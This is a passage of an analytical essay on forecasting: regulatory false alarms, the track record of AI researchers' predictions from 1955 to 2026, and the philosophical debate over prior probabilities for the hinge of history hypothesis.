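Snow's and Ehrlich's warnings are easy to remember, which makes them poor evidence of how often warnings fail. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published an attempt to count false alarms, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched books, articles and websites for alleged cases of over-regulation in health and the environment, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 such cases.

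A case counted as a false positive only if it met two conditions. Regulators must have suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, Hansen and Tickner looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and then for journal articles. Their list of cases breaks down as follows:

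| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The best-documented false positive is the swine flu programme of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a strain similar to the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. Every new strain that experts knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole country, and about 40 million people had been vaccinated before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The programme caused some deaths. Hansen and Tickner still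 doubt that the decision was wrong, given what experts knew and how many lives were at stake. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but his committee never formally discussed the idea.

The other false positives also had some basis. Saccharin did cause cancer in rats, but by a mechanism that turned out to be irrelevant to humans. The US Department of Agriculture rightly expected a corn disease to return in 1971, but the disease did far less damage than in 1970, probably because the weather had changed. Regulators were slow to allow irradiated food after early animal studies found harmful effects.

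Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with neglected warnings. Their count gives this only limited support, because it covers only warnings that someone had called false. It leaves out true warnings that nobody disputed and false ones that everyone forgot, so the four false positives among their 88 cases cannot be used to estimate how often warnings fail. Most of the cases came from a few works, written mainly by critics of regulation, yet 28 turned out to be real risks.

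Their definition also excludes many warnings that were false in the ordinary sense. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong and lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but it doesn't count because no regulator acted on it. Of the 32 cases with a clear verdict, 4 were false, or about 13%. If all 11 alarms that regulators ignored were also false, the share would be 15 out of 43, or 35%. That is probably too high, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Some of the 32 uncertain cases may also turn out to be false. In 2024, for example, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

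"Real risk" is also quite a low bar. Acid rain met it because it had damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, although a US government assessment in 1996 found that most forests were not known to be suffering. So a warning can count as real even if it greatly exaggerated the harm. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they publish the full list for others to check. The list includes no warning about nuclear war or mass famine. The two warnings with the widest reach, about the ozone layer and global warming, are among the 28 real risks.

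## AI researchers' forecasts of their own success, from 1955

The Franck Report could estimate how long a rival would take to build an atomic bomb because its signatories had helped to build one. The founders of artificial intelligence had weaker grounds for their forecasts, since nobody had made the machine they were predicting. Several of their best-known forecasts were decades too early. Over the past few years, though, most people who forecast AI have expected slower progress than actually occurred.

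### The Dartmouth summer and the first programs

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for funding for ten people to spend two months in 1956 working on how to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They thought that a well-chosen group working together for a summer could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems.

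Popular accounts exaggerate this forecast. In a conference talk, the researcher Stuart Armstrong described the organisers as "basically predicting AGI or near-AGI" from a few months' work. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.) They had promised much less, an advance on one problem out of several, and probably didn't achieve even that. The most impressive program at the workshop, the Logic Theorist, was largely complete before the summer began. McCarthy said fifty years later that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than the organisers had thought.

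Their confidence came from the result that a computer can imitate any machine that somebody can describe exactly. If the brain is a machine, a computer can therefore imitate it in principle. The organisers concluded that the major obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of it. Claude Shannon, one of the four organisers, pointed out in 1961 that one machine may imitate another extremely slowly, and that nobody could describe the brain exactly. Capacity also mattered more than the organisers thought. A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, a leading computer of the 1950s, according to Muehlhauser (2016).

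Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote the Logic Theorist with the programmer Cliff Shaw, had more evidence for their forecasts. Their program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Instead of trying every possible proof, it used rules of thumb that people use, such as working backwards from the goal and breaking it into smaller goals. *This Could Be Important* recounts, in "Allen Newell", that people had believed since Aristotle that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence, and that programs like this one seemed to reason.

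At an operations research meeting in 1957, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, which he and Newell published in 1958. (In an email to a colleague, Simon (1998) confirmed the dates and added that the predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test.) They were:

1. "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing
2. a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem"
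3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value"
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them

Simon supported his forecasts with examples. An extract in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) mentions a computer that designed small electric motors, another that played a fair game of checkers, and one at the University of Illinois that composed in the style of Palestrina.

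The programs did not generalise because the number of possibilities grows too fast as solutions get longer. If a problem offers ten choices at each step, a solution five steps long is one of 100,000 sequences, and a computer that checks a million a second can try them all in a tenth of a second. A solution twenty steps long is one of 10^20, and checking them all would take it about three million years. Rules of thumb cut the number of choices, but people had to supply good ones for each new kind of problem. Newell spent much of the next thirty years trying to overcome this inflexibility, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024).

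Chess took thirty years longer than Simon expected. *ComputerChess History*, written around 1990, reports that only the best computers played at master level in the early 1980s, but that machines sold in ordinary shops did by the end of the decade. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Many early researchers had cared about chess because they thought that understanding great chess would mean understanding intelligence. This turned out to be wrong, since Deep Blue won largely by examining some 200 million positions a second on special hardware that was of little use for anything else.

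It is harder to say when the prediction about a theorem came true. In 1976 a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, but people had designed the proof. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra by itself, though few mathematicians would call this a major result. The AI proofs of 2026 clearly fulfil the prediction, almost sixty years after its deadline.

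### Simon, Good and Minsky in the 1960s

Simon's most quoted forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. The forecast extended Simon's earlier optimism about reasoning programs to every kind of work, and it was wrong. However, the next sentence of his essay lists jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, meaning those where machines would outdo them by least. These included operating earth-moving equipment, some manual work and face-to-face services. So he was not forecasting the end of human employment, and he saw that rough physical surroundings would be difficult for machines.

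In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine could design better machines, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. Good opened his article by claiming that human survival depended on building one early, so he was also warning that delay was dangerous.

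Good expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, made of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. Small networks had already learned to tell simple patterns apart. But the simplest kind, which adds up its weighted inputs and responds if the total passes a threshold, cannot learn to respond only when exactly one of two inputs is on. If it does not respond when both are off, the threshold must be at least zero. If each input alone is then enough to pass the threshold, the two together must pass it as well. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a series of such limits in 1969, and funding for neural networks fell to almost nothing. Networks with more layers can avoid this problem, but researchers still lacked good ways to train them and computers large enough to run them. Shannon had noted in 1963 that simulated networks contained at most a few thousand cells;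 a human brain has about 86 billion.

Good revised his dates over time. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, and in 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, plus or minus ten years. He at least attached margins of error and odds to his guesses. A forecaster who calls something more probable than not should expect to be wrong fairly often, so the single miss in 2000 does not count heavily against him.

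Minsky was more confident. In 1967 he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". He pointed to programs that learned games, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary language. One of them, Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, solved algebra problems written in English. It matched sentences to stored patterns and turned them into equations, which worked as long as the sentences fitted. Language in general requires some knowledge of what the words refer to, as Shannon had suspected in 1963. In 1966 an official American committee found no immediate prospect of machines translating general scientific text.

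Minsky probably did not make the even bolder forecast that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970, which promised "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. He denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as able to explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach reported that other researchers commonly said "give us 15 years", but his many errors make his account weak evidence for that too.

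The table scores each forecast against its own deadline.

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth: a significant advance on at least one problem | 1955 | 1956 | Probably missed |
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Fulfilled in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | Fulfilled by 2026, arguably in 1996 |
| Simon and Newell: music that critics value | 1957 | 1967 | Fulfilled late, with no clear date |
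| Simon and Newell: psychology as programs | 1957 | 1967 | Missed, though such theories became common |
| Simon: any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | Missed, but narrower than usually reported |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky: AI substantially solved | 1967 | About 1997 | Missed |
| Minsky, according to *Life*: average human intelligence | 1970 | 1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied saying it |
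| Vernor Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 1993 | 2030 | Open |

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if machines with greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that people would have the means to create them within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. Whether that prediction failed depends on what counts as having the means. His 2030 deadline is still four years away, so it is too early to call that forecast a failure.

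### What other researchers expected

Muehlhauser found that most early papers on AI contained no forecast, so the optimists may have been unusual mainly in writing their views down. Shannon thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, argued with McCarthy and Minsky on a panel in 1961. Pierce asked "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" when Minsky offered to bet on what the IBM 704 would eventually read.

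The earliest survey dates from 1972. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. Almost three quarters correctly expected such machines to arrive after 1992, but more than half expected them by 2022, which was too early by most definitions.

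The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, to be poor, but concluded that it was largely correct about the methods of the time. In his talk, Armstrong gave a harsher reading, in which Dreyfus thought AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential. Both readings have some basis, because Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the 1960s, such as the one that beat him at chess in 1967.

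After about 1973, researchers became much more careful. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three made between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One of these was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, AI researchers warned that inflated expectations could bring an "AI winter". Hardly any AI researchers promised human-level machines for about twenty years, so the claim that every generation of them did is false.

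### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

The idea that AI is always about twenty years away owes much to Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which used a database of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect the predictions to be poor before examining them. Experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback on their mistakes, but someone predicting when the first thinking machine will arrive gets none for decades.

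The predictions differed widely. More than a third, whenever they were made, put AI 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which suggested that working on AI gave people no special knowledge of when it would arrive.

The comparison with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to errors in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study therefore no longer supports the claim that experts forecast no better than non-experts, though the correction does not show that the experts forecast well.

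The sample has problems too. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s (18), and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had assembled the collection, and people with other contacts might have produced a different set. The original database also seems to have counted the 1972 survey as a single prediction. *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace 2015) presents surveys alongside the individual predictions. Surveys are a better guide to what a field expects than the predictions its members chose to publish.

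A constant gap of twenty years is also only weak evidence of bad forecasting. Suppose that a forecaster in 1960 gave AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year and never learned anything that changed her estimate. By the formula used earlier for Snow's bombs, the chance that AI has arrived reaches one half after twenty years, so she would answer "twenty years" in 1960, in 1980 and in every other year until it arrived. Even if she was right about the yearly chance, there was a 1 in 8 chance that AI would take more than sixty years. The long wait is some evidence that she was too optimistic, but her repeating the same answer shows only that she had learned nothing new. The people who said 15 to 25 years in 2012 meant 2027 to 2037, so they may yet be right.

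In a follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases in detail, including Dartmouth and Dreyfus. They recommended wider margins of error, which is good advice because AI could arrive earlier or later than forecast. Most readers concluded that it would arrive later.

### When forecasts became too slow

In 2021 it was still unclear whether forecasts of AI progress tended to be too fast or too slow. An analysis that July of 64 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred (*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023)). Language models then improved faster in 2022 and 2023 than most experts expected, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

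A tournament held in 2022 is a cleaner test because participants gave their probabilities in advance. The 169 participants included superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and specialists in AI and other risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that the superforecasters underestimated it more. On four questions about AI benchmarks and the mathematical olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the specialists had given them 24.6%.

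Surveys of AI researchers moved in the same direction. In 2022, researchers who had published at leading conferences gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. But these dates depend on how the question is worded. When the 2023 survey asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, the answer was 2116, although a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. The dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

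Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen would have done well. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but his forecasts were also too slow. The table gives some of the comparisons, with one from a panel survey described below.

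| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
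| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | AI experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers' forecast about mathematics was 28 years too late, an error almost as large as Simon's about chess. Other forecasts were closer. In the first report from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. They still expected much less from AI than the heads of the leading companies did.

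The misses are correlated. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and that nobody knew in early 2025 whether this would last. His early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress stayed on the new one. One such misjudgement makes a dozen forecasts too low, so these errors are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of independent errors would be. Forecasts about the wider economy did better than those about benchmarks. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

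Some recent forecasts have also been too fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five claims by September 2026 and scored four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be among the most extreme. A more useful case is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had moved their forecasts earlier again, and all of them expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027.

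People who expected human-level AI soon have also done fairly well on short-term questions. Forecasters who answered the AI Futures Project's survey at the start of 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for machines better than humans at every cognitive task. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Most were early in AI careers, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome (Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*). Their success over one year makes 2030 somewhat more credible, but benchmarks test far less than every cognitive task.

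The expert panel has been slower to change its forecasts. In April and May 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports that, before the survey closed, a new model had nearly reached the software task length that the experts forecast for the end of the year.

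### Dates, possibility and importance

The early researchers were wrong about dates, but that doesn't mean they were wrong about whether machines could do these things or how much it would matter. In 1968 a critic could fairly say that Simon's chess prediction had failed, but a critic who concluded that no computer would ever beat the champion would have been proved wrong in 1997. The longest timescale that respondents to the 1972 survey could choose was "more than 50 years", so even a sceptic who chose it may have disagreed with Minsky only about the date.

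Excusing forecasters this way is risky because a claim without a deadline can never fail. Pierce teased Minsky for talking about things that nobody could prove would not happen. The claim that human-level AI will arrive is supported by what machines have achieved, not by the missed dates. Machines later did many of the particular things the founders had listed, such as winning at chess and proving important theorems, though often not by the methods the founders had in mind.

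How much AI will matter is less settled. Deep Blue's victory changed very little outside chess, so an achievement can prove less important than people expected. Good's belief that an intelligence explosion would make it unnecessary for anyone to work remains untested. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity as a technology of the century, a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans.

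For someone deciding when to start work, how late a forecast was matters more than whether it was late. Simon's ten-year forecast for chess took forty years to come true, four times as long as he predicted. Progress at 75% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027* would take about a third longer than forecast, though that comparison covers a much shorter period and things that are easier to measure. A five-year forecast would become twenty years with Simon's error and a little under seven with that of *AI 2027*.

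## How probable the hinge of history is before looking at the evidence

The hinge of history hypothesis is that the present is the most influential time there will ever be. A forecaster could be right about when human-level AI will arrive and still be wrong that its arrival makes the hypothesis true, because the present would have to be more influential than every other period, past and future, and there may be a great many of those. Philosophers have therefore argued about how sceptical to be of the hypothesis before considering any details about AI. Their starting probabilities range from about 1 in 20 to 1 in a million trillion.

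### Where the hypothesis comes from

Long before he wrote of a hinge, Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He went further in a talk at Oxford in 2015, saying it seemed fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. If so, this may be the most critical period in the history of the universe, because only humans could start a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for billions of years. MacAskill, who collected these remarks, found only one argument for them, which was Parfit's view that a disaster such as a large asteroid could end human history while everybody lives on one planet, and that the danger would lessen once people had spread to others.

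In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan told a similar story about planets in general. Intelligent creatures discover science and soon can build things that could destroy them. Some agree on limits and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

MacAskill points out that a time of perils supports the hinge hypothesis only if the risk of extinction is high now, will fall later and is unusually easy to reduce at present. If the risk will be higher in 300 years, the decisions of people living then may matter more. If it stays high for ever, there is little future to protect, since at a constant 10% a century humanity could expect to last only about ten more centuries. And if nobody can reduce the risk, knowing about it gives no one a reason to act.

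Another argument for the hypothesis is value lock-in, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. On this view, an intelligence explosion like the one Good described could, within days or weeks, produce an AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the first such system "might well get a decisive strategic advantage". Its goals would then determine how all the resources within humanity's reach are used, or, if people had aligned it, their preferences would. Either way, almost everything that matters for the long run would happen within a few decades.

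### A random place among everyone who will ever live

MacAskill made these ideas into a claim precise enough to assign a probability. He defines influentialness as how much good resources can be expected to do if spent directly. He applies it to people as well as periods, because a farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that make a period influential. His version of the hypothesis, which he labels HH, is that we are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests this could mean the top million.

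HH is a stronger claim than Parfit's, because it is about people alive today, while Parfit was writing about the next few centuries. MacAskill intended this difference, because if the most influential time is 200 years away, a philanthropist today has a reason to save for it.

MacAskill's prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, the rule that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who ever lives. If n people ever live and m of them have some property, the chance that a random person has it is m/n. For example, a Scot who knows nothing else about herself has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland. For the hinge of history hypothesis, MacAskill replaces the population of Scotland with estimates of how many people are still to come.

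| Assumption about the future | People to come | Chance of being in the top million |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious round figure | 100 trillion | 1 in 100 million |
| A billion more years on Earth, with a billion people a century | 10,000 trillion | 1 in 10 billion |
| The same around 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way | A trillion trillion | 1 in a million trillion |

The last of these is roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row.

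However, these are the chances for one person picked at random, and a claim about a whole generation is more likely to be true. About 8 billion people are alive now. If they are among 100 trillion present and future people, the chance that the most influential of them is alive today is 1 in 12,500. With a trillion trillion people, it is 1 in 125 trillion. Counting by generation therefore raises the probability a lot, but if the future is vast, the hypothesis is still very unlikely before looking at the evidence.

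A very low prior demands very strong evidence. Raising 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance may supply a Bayes factor of around 3, and that a Bayes factor of 100 counts as decisive. The case for a time of perils or for value lock-in rests on informal arguments about events that have not happened, and he doubts that these can be millions of times stronger than a good trial. (He also suspects that people who reach such a conclusion have probably reasoned badly somewhere.)

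People living in a million years may not matter here, because nobody can pass money on to them. MacAskill therefore considers a restricted claim, which compares people today only with those who will live over the next 1,000 years. If there are 100 billion of them, the chance of being in the top million rises to 1 in 100,000. He still thinks the claim is unlikely. The usual reasons for calling this period special, such as rapid economic growth and everybody living on one planet, could apply equally well to any time in the next few centuries.

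### Ord's alternative prior

Toby Ord replied in the comments under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 essay in which MacAskill first made the argument. Ord agreed that the evidence could not overcome such a low prior, but he thought the prior was wrong because extinction and permanent value lock-in can each happen only once. If either happens early, it can't happen later, so an early century is more likely than a late one to contain the decisive event.

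Suppose that every century which begins without such an event has the same chance, h, of containing one. The chance that the event first happens in century n is then

h × (1 − h)^(n − 1)

which shrinks as n grows. Nobody knows h, so Ord turned to Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every value of h between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. Averaging over those values gives a chance of 1/(n + 1) that n centuries pass without the event, and a chance of 1/(n + 2) that n + 1 centuries do. A run of n quiet centuries therefore continues for one more with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), and

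chance of the event in the next century = 1/(n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If no decisive event has happened yet, the chance of one this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers a variant, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of h near 0 and 1. This changes the formula to 1/(2n + 2) and lowers the chance to about 1 in 4,000.

Ord also thinks we should measure history in lives rather than years. He estimates that about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century is more like a twentieth of human history so far than a two-thousandth. The chance of a decisive event then becomes about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys prior. Another commenter counted the total years people have lived, which gives more weight to recent generations because they live longer, and got between 1 in 7 and 1 in 14.

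Raising a prior of 1 in 20 to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 2, while raising MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100 million to the same level takes a factor of about 10 million.

### The dispute over Laplace's rule

MacAskill accepted that early people may well have more influence than later ones, and that it makes sense to count people instead of centuries. But he thought Ord's rule went much too far, and one of his objections was that its results depend on when the count begins. His examples, with rounded dates, work out as follows.

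| Start of the count | Centuries so far | Chance for the next century |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 3 | 1 in 5 |
| Civilisation | 100 | 1 in 102 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 2,000 | 1 in 2,002 |
| The genus *Homo* | 25,000 | About 1 in 25,000 |
| Mammals | 2 million | About 1 in 2 million |

Ord answered that the starting date matters much less when one counts lives, because early human populations were so small that going back another million years adds relatively few people. This only deals with early starting dates, because a count that begins with the industrial revolution still makes a decisive event look much more likely. But MacAskill's prior is hardly less arbitrary, since it needs an end date as well as a start date, as another commenter pointed out.

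MacAskill also objected that the rule's probabilities do not add up to one. Imagine that only three people will ever live. The rule gives the first a chance of 1/2 of being the most influential. If it is not the first, the second has a chance of 1/3, and if it is neither of them, the third has a chance of 1/4. The total is

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

Yet one of the three must be the most influential. Similarly, the first person to live would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history, even if she expected billions of people to live after her.

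Ord replied that he would not use the rule for a question like that, where the number of people is known. He would use it where the number is very uncertain, or where an early event rules out a later one. This seems a good but incomplete answer, because a lock-in may never happen, whereas somebody has to be the strongest person ever. In the example, the missing quarter of the probability is the chance that all three people live and die without a lock-in.

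The two philosophers were also assigning probabilities to different claims. Ord's 1 in 20 is the chance of a decisive event this century. MacAskill was asking whether people today are the most influential, and he pointed out that a lock-in might be coming that nobody alive can influence. Ord accepted the distinction but thought it made less difference than MacAskill supposed. He argued that if the next century turned out to be humanity's last, hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that it, or the present one, was the most influential. He therefore suspected that MacAskill's method proves too much, because it seems to make extinction or lock-in next century almost impossible merely by counting future people.

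Under Ord's own prior, which follows Laplace's rule, the event had a 91% chance of happening in the first ten centuries and an 8% chance in the next ninety. The chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without it was only 1 in 2,001. When someone asked about this, Ord said that it "reflects poorly on the prior" but does not quite rule the prior out. His first comment had described these spans, each ten times as long as the last, as equally likely to contain the event, which is roughly true only if the event has not happened before the span begins.

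MacAskill thought that so many quiet centuries should shift belief strongly towards priors under which decisive events are rare. For example, suppose someone starts with equal confidence in Laplace's rule and in a constant chance of 1 in a million per century. After 2,000 quiet centuries, she should be 99.95% confident in the constant chance, because it made that outcome almost certain, while Laplace's rule made it very unlikely. Her overall chance of a decisive event this century would then be about 1 in 800,000.

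This calculation counts the Stone Age as a time when a decisive event could have happened, but hunter-gatherers had no way to fix the world's values permanently and no weapon that could kill everyone. Carl Shulman, who advises donors on existential risk, suggested in the same discussion that the chance of lock-in should depend more on the level of technology than on the passage of time. If he is right, the uneventful centuries before modern technology are weak evidence about the risk in a century with advanced AI. They are then an equally weak basis for Ord's 1 in 2,000 and for MacAskill's view that decisive events are rare.

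### Mogensen's correction

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a different problem in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). He grants the self-sampling assumption but argues that MacAskill applied it to the wrong claim. HH includes the assumption that humanity will last long enough to have an astronomical number of descendants, whereas for Parfit the hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. People who knew that HH was true would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction this century, because they would know that humanity was going to survive.

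Mogensen therefore considers a version in which the future population is astronomical only in expectation, meaning on average over all the possibilities. The prior is then the average of 1/N, where N is the population, which can differ greatly from 1 divided by the expected population.

Suppose a guest at a party knows that the host secretly admires exactly one guest. The party is equally likely to have 2 guests or 2,000 (invented numbers). Her chance of being the admired guest is 1 in 2 if the party is small and 1 in 2,000 if it is large, which averages to about 1 in 4. Nearly all of this comes from the small party. Dividing 1 by the expected number of guests, which is 1,001, would wrongly give 1 in 1,001.

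The same thing happens with the future of humanity. Let N be the number of present and future people in millions, so that the chance of being in the top million is 1/N. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. In that case N is 7,700. Adding a 90% chance of a trillion trillion people, for which N is 10^18, gives

0.1 × 1/7,700 + 0.9 × 1/10^18 ≈ 1/77,000

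The second term is far too small to affect the average of 1/N, so the prior is about 1 in 77,000, thirteen orders of magnitude higher than 1 in a million trillion. Dividing 1 by the expected population would have given almost exactly MacAskill's figure, because the huge population dominates the average of N.

MacAskill's 2019 essay made this mistake. He gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which by itself makes the expected future a million centuries long. From this he inferred a prior of 1 in a million that this century is the most influential. In March 2020 he added a correction, saying that 1/n is the prior conditional on civilisation lasting n centuries. He also argued that it is enough to discuss the combined claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. People who believe in a time of perils or a coming lock-in think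 this combined claim is probably true if humanity acts wisely.

That is a fair description of what they believe, and it brings back the low prior. In Mogensen's example, the chance of being in the top million is still 1 in a million trillion if the future is vast. But it is odd to set short futures aside, because what people do now may determine whether the future is short. A generation that dies out in a catastrophe it could have prevented had as much influence as any generation could have, even though it has no descendants to be compared with. A prior that considers only worlds with long futures leaves out such catastrophes, which are central to the idea of a time of perils.

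MacAskill could also compare us only with people who have lived so far. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so the chance of being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that a philanthropist can't send money to the past, so only present and future people matter for the choice between spending and saving. MacAskill himself also thinks the present is more influential than any earlier time.

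### Living near the beginning

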